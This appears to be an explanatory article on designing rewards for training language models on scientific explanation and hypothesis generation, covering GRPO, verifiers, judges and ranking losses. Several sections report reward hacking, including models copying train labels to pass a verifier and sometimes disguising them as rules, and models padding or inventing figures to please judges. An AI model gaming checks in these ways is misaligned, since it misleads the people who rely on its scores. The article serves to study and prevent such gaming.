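# Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning and Hypothesis Generation in Language Models

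## How a reward trains a language model, and why science makes rewards hard to write

Designing a reward for scientific reasoning means deciding how to score a language model's scientific work with a single number during training. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes text, a scorer rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The method's best-known successes in reasoning came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell a right answer from a wrong one. Developers now also use it to train models to explain findings, propose hypotheses and plan research. A computer usually can't check whether that work is right, so the score has to serve as a proxy for scientific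 quality.

### Explanation, hypothesis, research idea, research plan

Suppose a grower notices that after three weeks, tomato seedlings on the east bench of a greenhouse are taller than seedlings of the same variety on the west bench. An *explanation* is an account of why something is so, from which the observation should follow. For example, a heating pipe runs under the east bench, and seedlings with warm roots grow faster. A *hypothesis* is a testable claim about what is the case or what an experiment will show, such as that west-bench seedlings on heated mats will match the east bench within three weeks. A *research idea* proposes a question or a method, usually at about the length of an abstract. The grower might propose heating the soil instead of the air to produce the same crop with less fuel. A *research plan* describes how to pursue and test a goal that someone has already set.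 For example, the grower could randomly assign sixty trays to heated or unheated mats on both benches, give them equal light and water, and have the plants measured by someone who does not know which trays were heated.

These four need to be scored differently. The hypothesis will turn out true or false. The explanation can be wrong even if its prediction comes true, because something else may have made the seedlings tall. The idea can be judged only on whether it is new, feasible and worth the trouble, not on whether it is true. An experienced colleague can often spot a flaw in the plan before anyone carries it out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) chose plans as their training target partly for that reason. They left judgments of novelty and value to the human researchers who write the goals.

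### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain the seedlings. The policy writes several outputs for that prompt, which differ because it draws its tokens at random. A scorer gives each output a *reward*. The algorithm then compares the rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in the better outputs more probable and those in the worse outputs less probable. The next round uses new prompts and the slightly altered policy.

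*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 outputs per question. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

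DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, and measures each output against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It compares each output with the other outputs for the same prompt, through a quantity called the *advantage*:

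$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. If four explanations of the seedlings have rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04. Their average is 0.02, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14. The advantages are therefore +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first explanation more likely and the last one less likely, while the middle two do not directly change the model.

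If the rewards were instead 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, the advantages would be exactly the same. GRPO uses only how outputs compare with one another, so a difference of 0.02, which may be just noise in the scorer, changes the policy as much as a difference of 0.2. The advantages also don't reflect the overall quality of the group, so if all four explanations are poor, training still reinforces the least poor one.

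A group whose outputs all earn the same reward provides no learning signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the relative weight of questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes. If 8 of 16 outputs are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1, but if only one is right, it gets 3.87. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which applies this kind of training to biology questions, removes the normalization to avoid that bias.

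In the usual set-up, every token of an output receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the reward. If an explanation reaches the right conclusion through a false middle step, training makes that step more likely along with the rest of the explanation.

Most versions of the loop also include a *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training. The estimate that GRPO uses for each token is

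$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token. If the two agree, the penalty is zero. If the policy has made the token twice as likely, it is about 0.19, and if ten times as likely, about 1.40. A coefficient sets how much this counts: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, only 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the policy could travel a long way in stages. Some recent work on mathematics drops the penalty altogether. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so with a rule-based check of the answers, and *Reasoning Curriculum* does so to encourage exploration. That seems reasonable where the reward is nearly always right. Where it is an opinion, the case for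 keeping the policy close to home is stronger.

### Verifiers, reward models and LLM judges

The training loop works the same way whatever produces the reward. One possible source is a *verifier*, a program that checks an output against data, a known answer or a formal condition. It might compare a number with the answer key or run code on test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) named training with a verifier *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). RLVR replaces the learned scorer of earlier methods with a verification function and keeps the KL penalty.

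That learned scorer is a *reward model*, a model trained on preferences or outcomes to score or compare outputs. Usually, people or machines mark which of two answers is better, and training adjusts the reward model to score that answer higher. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to do the scoring, with no special training. Developers often use the two together. For its general-purpose chat data, DeepSeek prompted one of its models to compare pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled, kept the pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model on 66,000 of them.

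*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often call reward models "verifier models" as well. The distinction is worth keeping because a verifier relies on something outside the language model and fails where no such thing exists. Reward models and judges can score any text, but their scores can be badly wrong.

RLVR can be used in science wherever someone can write questions with known answers. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice questions, nearly half in chemistry and most of the rest in biology and physics, with a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. But picking the right option out of four to eight is an exam skill, and a random guess is right at least one time in eight. This kind of reward also can't score the four products in the greenhouse, because none of them has an answer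 key.

### Why mathematics is easier to reward

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result (Lean community blog, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The process relied on human judgment only for the formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Their vetting mattered because a verifier is useful only if it checks the right condition. Two separate tools then confirmed that the proof established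 that statement. Checking the answer to an ordinary training question is much faster, because a program only has to compare two numbers, which takes well under a second.

The hypothesis about the heated mats is simple, but testing it takes three weeks and a greenhouse bench. Training R1-Zero required about 5.3 million scored outputs (32 × 16 × 10,400). No greenhouse can run that many trials, and a drug trial takes years. Goel and colleagues add that in medicine nobody can build a faithful simulator, and that carrying out a half-trained model's plans on real patients would be unethical and wasteful.

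Even experiments that run on a computer can be impractical to repeat throughout training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the policy proposes ways to improve a language model, and scoring a proposal accurately requires training that model. Doing this over the policy's whole training run would take too much compute, so the reward comes from a second language model that predicts the gain from records of past experiments. *SCI-PRM* (2026) describes the same obstacle with protein-folding simulations and other specialist software, which are too slow to call at every training step, and instead uses a reward model that scores the reasoning and tool use.

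Another approach is to invent the world being studied, so that the answer is known. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives an agent a claimed treatment effect, a laboratory's data table and quality-control log, and a budget for new experiments. A verifier then checks the decisions the agent commits to. Between the 8th and 16th training updates, the success rate in unseen worlds of this type rose from 0.579 to 0.721. In worlds about comparing methods, which that training run did not include, it fell from 0.172 to 0.125, a difference of three episodes out of 64 that may be chance. Still, a run that included method-comparison worlds reached 0.328 on them, so there is little sign that the skill transferred on its own. The result comes from a single training seed.

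Another difficulty is that several hypotheses may fit the same observation. The east bench also gets the morning sun, and the grower may water it first. Warm roots, more light and better watering each predict taller seedlings, so a reward for fitting the observation scores all three alike and doesn't train the policy to prefer the true one. A better experiment would distinguish them, but then the reward can't be given until the experiment is done.

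The value of a research idea takes even longer to judge. Whether heating the soil was a good idea depends on fuel prices, what other growers try and whether anybody builds on the result. That may take a decade to become clear, while a training run lasts days or weeks.

### Reward hacking

People who train models on open-ended science nearly always use a proxy as the reward, meaning a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with quality. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure.

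A model can exploit a flawed reward without any intent to deceive. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to explanations that contain a specific figure, such as "root temperature was 4°C higher". Before training, the policy includes such figures mostly when the prompt supplies data, and those explanations really are better, so the judge looks sound when someone tests it. Training then makes figures more likely everywhere, including in answers to prompts with no data, where the policy can only make them up. The reward goes up even as the explanations get worse. The judge hasn't changed, but training has moved the policy away from the kind of text in which figures were linked to quality.

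*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalizes this point by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a starting policy. Under the definition restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. In science, this would mean that the fully trained model proposes worse research than it did before training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) set a stricter standard, calling a proxy unhackable only if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives the model nothing to learn from. An unhackable proxy is more feasible when the set of policies is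 finite. The KL penalty can be read as relying on the proxy to remain informative about the true reward near the starting policy.

DeepSeek measured this effect in its own training, where the reward from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. It had already excluded reward models from reasoning tasks to avoid this problem, and it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling pure reinforcement learning as an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward.

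Reward hacking can occur even when the correct answer is known. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the policy had to reason about two research ideas and then predict which would do better. The reward depended on whether the prediction was correct and on the format of the output. The first runs produced consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, possibly because a guess between two options is right half the time. The remedy was to fine-tune the model on examples of complete reasoning before reinforcement learning. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trains models to generate research ideas, requires a reward to judge qualities such as novelty and feasibility accurately, and to withstand a policy that learns to imitate superficial signs of them.

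### The order of work

This suggests that developers should first decide what to score, since a hypothesis may be checkable against a fact but a research idea is not. They can then choose the reward signal, using a verifier where one exists and otherwise a reward model or a judge, perhaps with a rubric (a list of separate requirements) to make the scoring more specific. Before training, they should test the signal on outputs whose quality is already known. During training, the policy's outputs increasingly reflect the signal, including its mistakes, and a test on the old outputs cannot reveal this. Developers therefore also have to watch for hacking during training, above all for over-optimization, when the reward still rises but true quality does not. Finally, they should validate the trained model with a method that never supplied the reward. Goel and colleagues used an automated grader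 throughout development, then had human experts spend 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training.

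## Scoring an explanation

Before rewarding good explanations, a developer has to decide what makes one good. Philosophers don't agree on what an explanation is. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, mentions more than half a dozen rival models. In the deductive model, an explanation is a sound argument that includes a law of nature and has the observation as its conclusion. In the causal model, it describes how the observation came about, and in the unifying model, it connects the observation to the rest of what we know. Reward designers have mostly used more practical criteria.

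### What a good explanation might do

One criterion is that the observation should follow from the explanation, which a program can check in a formal setting. *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) trains a model to explain sets of observations in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The main reward is the Jaccard similarity between the observations and the items the explanation picks out, which is the number of items the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If four proteins need explaining and an explanation picks out six, including those four, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. An explanation loses reward for covering too much as well as too little. Explanations in ordinary prose are harder to check this way, and rival explanations can all fit the same observation, as warm roots, morning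 sun and better watering did for the grower's seedlings.

A more demanding criterion is *simulatability*, which is how much the explanation helps a person or a program predict new cases. A developer can measure it by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. But some statements predict well without explaining anything. For example, "Seedlings on the east bench grow taller" correctly predicts the next batch but doesn't identify the cause.

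An explanation that names a mechanism implies what will happen if somebody intervenes. A scorer can easily tell whether a text names a mechanism, but not whether that mechanism was at work in the case being explained.

Simplicity is another criterion, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The last criterion is resemblance to an expert's account. It requires only a reference text and a way to compare texts, but it also rewards repeating the expert's mistakes. Cabrera recalls that most physicists rejected Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light consists of particles for about 20 years because it clashed with the wave theory. Rewarding a model for matching physicists' accounts from 1910 would have trained it not to propose that hypothesis.

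### Why the best explanation can be false

Inference to the best explanation means believing the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. It often works. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed because an unseen planet best explained the odd orbit of Uranus. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), hardly anyone now thinks that explanatory power and truth are necessarily connected. The entry cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated how likely the event was. In others, people greatly overrated the probability of simple explanations. In another set of experiments, though, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. So explanatory quality is some evidence of truth, but a policy rewarded for it can also raise its score by becoming more persuasive.

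Two objections by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen also apply to training. One is that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". GRPO has the same problem because it reinforces the least poor output in a group, even if the policy never generates the heating pipe explanation. Defenders of inference to the best explanation reply that the best explanation must also be good enough. In training, that would mean adding an absolute threshold to the comparison within the group.

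The other objection is that a more explanatory theory must make more claims, which gives it more ways of being false. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is obvious only when one theory extends the other. Padding an explanation extends it in this way, so the added claims can make the text more satisfying but cannot make the whole text more likely to be true.

### Rewarding the form

The crudest rewards look only at the surface of the text. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on 2,000 medical prompts. For an answer of $n$ words, $V$ of them distinct, the reward is

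$$f = \min\left(\frac{n}{50},\,1\right) + \frac{V}{n} + 0.3\,p - 0.3\,s$$

where $p$ is 1 if the answer contains sentence punctuation and $s$ is 1 if it has fewer than five words. The reward cannot fall below 0.01.

After training, average length on 100 held-out prompts had risen from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens, and the number of sentences from 2.1 to 4.6. Since the reward increases with length and punctuation, this shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the medical content improved. Mishra and colleagues say that the reward ignores medical correctness and safety, and that a long, varied, wrong answer could score well. They saw no apparent loss of accuracy when they compared answers to five prompts, but five is too few to rule one out. The formula also doesn't fit the reported training curve. An answer with the trained model's average length and word variety would score about 1.85,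 while the reported rewards mostly averaged around 0.5, so the code may have differed from the formula. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) uses a similar reward for explaining recommendations to users, with a target of 40 words and points for relevant keywords and punctuation.

A developer can instead reward the form of the reasoning. Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, built Graph-PRefLexOR, a family of models for materials science. The models work in phases: they explore possible mechanisms, draw a graph of concepts and the relations between them, extract patterns from the graph, and then write a hypothesis. An 8-billion-parameter version has a model card, lamm-mit's *Model Summary and Training Method*, which gives the weights of the reward:

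| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Final answer matches a reference answer | 0.30 |
| The graph alone is enough to reconstruct the answer | 0.25 |
| Required sections are present and the graph is machine-readable | 0.15 |
| The graph is structurally sound | 0.10 |
| The graph's concepts are diverse | 0.10 |
| The graph has depth and non-trivial connections | 0.10 |

An outside language model is the judge. Only the first component clearly depends on whether the answer is right, and the last four, worth 0.45 together, concern form. A graph in which sunlight causes tall seedlings is as sound and well connected as one in which warm roots cause them.

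On 100 open-ended questions from the materials science and mechanics literature, Pal and colleagues report improvements of 40–65% over the base models and two to three times the semantic diversity. The largest gains were in how easily a reader can trace the reasoning, which is close to what the format and graph terms reward. Traceable reasoning lets a materials scientist examine each link and find a bad one, but it isn't evidence that the links are true.

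### Comparing with a reference

Comparing the explanation with an expert's brings in content. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, did this for the Italian medical-school entrance exam, using questions that tutors had already explained step by step. A small model, the encoder, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is

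$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\left[\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) - \cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $v_{\text{gen}}$ is the embedding of the policy's explanation, $v_{\text{gt}}$ that of the tutor's, and $v_{\text{ref}}$ an average over texts from the dataset. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The subtraction is needed because any two explanations tend to look alike to the encoder. If an explanation has a cosine of 0.85 with the tutor's text and 0.65 with the average, it earns 4 × 0.20, or 0.80. The policy also earned 1 point for the correct final answer, 1 for correct tags, and a further reward for writing out some reasoning.

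Pappone and colleagues then swapped the similarity term for other rewards and had three language models compare the resulting explanations on logic, mathematics and physics questions. Explanations trained with the similarity reward earned an Elo rating of 1554, against 1507 with ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap) and 1481 with a reward from an LLM judge. On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. The choice of reward hardly changed accuracy, which in a related comparison was 0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with each of the other two. The ratings also rely on language models as judges, which can accept plausible errors.

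Pappone and colleagues note that the reward is only as good as the encoder and the reference explanations. Even a perfect reference gives only one correct explanation, and there may be others. For example, when an airliner accelerates, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts forward. One explanation is that air builds up at the back of the cabin and pushes the balloon. Another is that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, and helium balloons rise against gravity. Cabrera takes this example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who considered both explanations correct. If the reference gives one of them, a similarity reward will probably score the other lower.

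### Learning to rank explanations

A reward model can instead learn from several explanations of the same thing, graded from good to bad. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, worked with pairs of sentences in which the first supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. Each pair came with five explanations of the relation, running from "gold" to "nonsense". Their best-performing training loss, ListNet, turns both the grades and the model's scores into shares that add up to 1, and penalizes the mismatch:

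$$L = -\sum_i P_y(i)\log P_f(i), \qquad P_y(i)=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad P_f(i)=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the grade of explanation $i$ and $f_i$ is the model's score for it. For two explanations graded 1 and 0, the target shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores them equally and falls to its minimum of 0.58 if the model scores the first explanation 1 point higher than the second.

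The usual alternative, regression, trains the model to reproduce each grade separately. The resulting model tended to give every explanation nearly the same score. For the sentence pair "A man is playing guitar on stage" and "A musician is performing", its scores ranged from 0.51 for the gold explanation to 0.48 for a sentence about penguin migration and umbrellas, while ListNet's ranged from 0.91 to 0.13. When Bailleux and colleagues used the scores as rewards for PPO, training with the regression model never converged. Training with ListNet converged in 1,000 steps, with a 9% error rate, compared with 34% for regression.

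This compression would matter less under GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's scores. In the guitar example, the ListNet scores become advantages from +1.42 to −1.41, and the regression scores still give advantages from +1.03 to −1.54. But GRPO can't correct a wrong order. On 200 held-out examples, the ListNet model put 87% of pairs in the intended order and the regression model only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

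The intended order is itself questionable. People wrote the gold explanations, but templates produced the other four levels, and the ordering was fixed by design. Several larger models ranked the sets perfectly, possibly by detecting the templates. The grading rule also adds 0.03 for words such as "because" and subtracts 0.10 from gold and good explanations with fewer than 15 words. "Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance" is a gold explanation, but it loses 0.10 because it has only ten words. The low levels contain wrong labels and gibberish, so the reward model's training data includes few explanations that are well written, on topic and false.

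### Rewarding what an explanation predicts

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards the simulatability of a model's explanations of its own behavior. The model describes how it acts in a certain kind of situation and, separately, acts in one. A scorer then rates how well the description predicts the action. Training can change either the description or the behavior to make them match.

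In their first experiment the model learned to imitate 100 biased coins. For half of the coins it saw only sequences of flips and never the probability of heads. The policy then stated a probability $p$ for a coin, and the reward checked this against $h$ heads and $t$ tails that the model itself had produced:

$$\phi = \frac{h\log p + t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

The reward is highest when the stated probability equals the observed frequency. With 70 heads and 30 tails, for example, stating 0.7 earns −0.61, 0.5 earns −0.69 and 0.9 earns −0.76. On ten coins not used in this training, the $R^2$ between stated and actual frequencies rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model given the true probabilities of the training coins reached 0.62 on the same ten.

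In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote rules about which requests it refuses. No formula can score such a rule, so eight jurors judged whether each response complied with it. The jurors were copies of the model prompted with conflicting ethical views. To test the rules, Pres and colleagues had Google's Gemini predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. They report the gain as a share of the greatest gain possible:

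$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with rule} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a rule raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, the gain is 0.75. Training the explanations raised the gain from −0.09, meaning the rules slightly lowered accuracy, to 0.81. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse according to its rule. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

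In naive versions of the reward, the model often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" everywhere, which is consistent with almost anything. The remedies included asking for concrete criteria and using jurors who would read a vague rule differently. A subtler problem appears in the published examples. The trained model complied when asked to draft a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a company's projects. Its rule for such requests prohibited instructions for credit-card hacking, suicide and physical harm. All eight jurors accepted the rule, although their instructions said to reject one that was irrelevant to the request. The rule predicts that the model will comply but doesn't explain why.

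Training the model's behavior to match the explanation instead cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety benchmark from 15% to 0.5%. In science, only the explanation can be changed, since a grower can't train tomatoes to match it. Pres and colleagues also found that the training data must include cases on both sides of a rule. When they applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a model that rarely refuses, vague and specific rules could score the same. Likewise, test cases in science would have to be ones on which rival explanations predict different results.

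### Two explanations of the same seedlings

Suppose later experiments show that the heating pipe accounts for the whole difference in height between the benches. A policy has written two explanations. The first is fluent and wrong:

> Morning sun reaches the east bench first, so its seedlings begin photosynthesis earlier each day. The extra light supplies more sugar to the growing tips, so stems lengthen faster and leaves expand sooner. Over three weeks, this daily growth makes the seedlings taller than those on the shaded west side.

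The second is terse and right:

> A heating pipe warms the east bench, and warm roots grow faster.

The surface-feature scores below follow from the formula. The fluent text has 50 words, 47 distinct, so it scores 1 + 0.94 + 0.3. The terse text has 12 words, all distinct, so it scores 0.24 + 1 + 0.3. The prediction scores follow from the assumption about the pipe. The scores marked "illustrative" are invented, but the structure rows use the real weights.

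| Reward | Fluent, wrong | Terse, right | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the original observation | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Surface features | 2.24 | 1.54 | Wrong |
| Structured phases, terse answer has no graph (illustrative) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Wrong |
| Structured phases, both have graphs (illustrative) | 0.70 | 0.85 | Right |
| Learned ranking (illustrative) | 0.80 | 0.65 | Wrong |
| Similarity to a correct reference (illustrative) | 0.56 | 0.72 | Right |
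| Predicts two more batches on the same benches | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Tie |
| Predicts what happens with heated mats on the west bench, and with the pipe off | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Right |

In the first structure row, the wrong answer gets every point except the 0.30 for correctness. If the judge also withheld the 0.25 for a useful graph, the wrong answer would still score 0.45 and win. Once the policy draws a graph every time, correctness can decide which answer scores higher, even if the right answer's graph is sparse. The ranking scores assume that the reward model has learned to favor "because" and penalize short explanations, as the grading rule does. The similarity result would probably reverse if the expert who wrote the reference had also named the sun as the cause.

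The last two rows apply the idea behind Self-CTRL to plants, which Pres and colleagues did not do. The pipe and the morning sun are both on the east side, so repeating the original conditions can't distinguish the two explanations, but changing the heat without changing the light can.

Combining rewards doesn't automatically help. The similarity and surface-feature scores add up to 2.80 for the wrong explanation and 2.26 for the right one. The right explanation scores 0.16 higher on similarity but 0.70 lower on surface features, so it gets the higher total only if the surface-feature score has less than about 0.23 times the weight of the similarity score.

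## Checking a hypothesis against data or a known answer

When data or a known answer exists, a verifier can test a proposed rule on labeled examples, compare a proposed molecule with a specification, or match a final answer against an answer key. Each check covers only the condition written into it, and training raises the probability of any output that meets that condition.

### Three kinds of check

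The usual check tests whether a rule covers every positive example and no negative one. It does not show whether the rule holds for other cases.

Checking a specification works in much the same way. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) defines a function $v(c,m)$ that is positive if molecule $m$ meets the criteria in prompt $c$, and 0 otherwise. The criteria might be that the molecule is chemically valid, that its QED is at least 0.9, or that its Tanimoto similarity to a given molecule is at least 0.6. QED is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of known drugs. Tanimoto similarity is the Jaccard similarity of two molecules' sets of structural fragments. If the molecules have 30 and 28 fragments and share 22 of them, their similarity is 22/36, or 0.61, which meets the threshold. A program can calculate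 all of this exactly, but meeting the criteria doesn't show that a chemist could make the molecule or that the molecule would treat a disease.

A correct final answer does not show how the policy reached it. The answer key may also be wrong. White (2025), a co-founder of the research organization FutureHouse, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, were probably invalid.

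Some rewards give partial credit so that the model can also learn from near misses. *Logos* (2026), which trains a model to design molecules, gives a weight of 0.2 to an exact match with the reference molecule and another 0.2 to a smoothed version of that match. It also rewards structural similarity, valid formatting and reasoning above a minimum length. A model can satisfy the length term by padding, as with the surface-feature reward for medical explanations, although *Logos* also penalizes excessive length.

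### Which trains go east

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied the first kind of check. Their prompts describe some trains and the cars they pull, state which trains go east and which go west, and ask for a minimal logical rule that separates them. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is:

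`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

This means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. But a model can also answer:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The second answer copies the labels from the prompt and predicts nothing about a third train. An *extensional* verifier, which checks only whether the given trains get the right labels, accepts both answers. Comparing the answer with a reference rule wouldn't work well either, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

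The solution is *isomorphic perturbation testing*. A program renames the objects, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but leaves properties such as "red" unchanged. It then rechecks the model's original answer on the renamed task.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with a red car go east | Pass | Pass |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Pass | Fail |

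An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

Helff and colleagues ran it on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The eight models trained without RLVR took no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. The breakdown below comes from their results by difficulty tier, which differ from these totals by one in places.

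| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Solved with a real rule, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

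GPT-5-nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. Without it, shortcuts still increase with difficulty, from 4 in the easier half of the tasks to 128 in the harder half. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5-nano found a real rule 3% of the time and took a shortcut 184 times. An extensional verifier would therefore have given it a score of about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%.

The link between shortcuts and RLVR is less clear. Two of the Olmo models had RLVR and took no shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. However, Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same training as Olmo-3 32B but more RLVR, took 13 shortcuts.

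Some shortcuts were obvious lists of trains, but others looked like rules. One answer from GPT-5 classified a train as eastbound if it had one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut, but the prompt had asked for a rule, which could explain the format just as well.

Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps each with the same set-up, except that one run used the extensional check as its reward and the other used the isomorphic check. In the extensional run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the isomorphic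 run, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, the extensional check was enough to produce the shortcuts.

These results come from one run of each kind with a 7-billion-parameter model, on a single benchmark about trains. A flawed verifier doesn't always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. A policy has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, and copying labels out of the prompt is probably easier to discover than a flaw in a test program. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on a badly specified reward.

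### Right answers without a derivation

Final-answer checks have a similar weakness. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that reach the answer through guessing, search or recall instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. To audit a solution, they asked whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it bypasses the skill being tested rather than using it in a different way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a guess fits some of the conditions.

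Two example chemistry solutions both test candidate compounds. In the clean one, the model first derives an equation from the data that any solution must satisfy. It then tries iron, checks every condition and uses the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the other, the model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulfate, confirms that its metal content is 81%, and stops without working out that thallium carbonate would be 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%.

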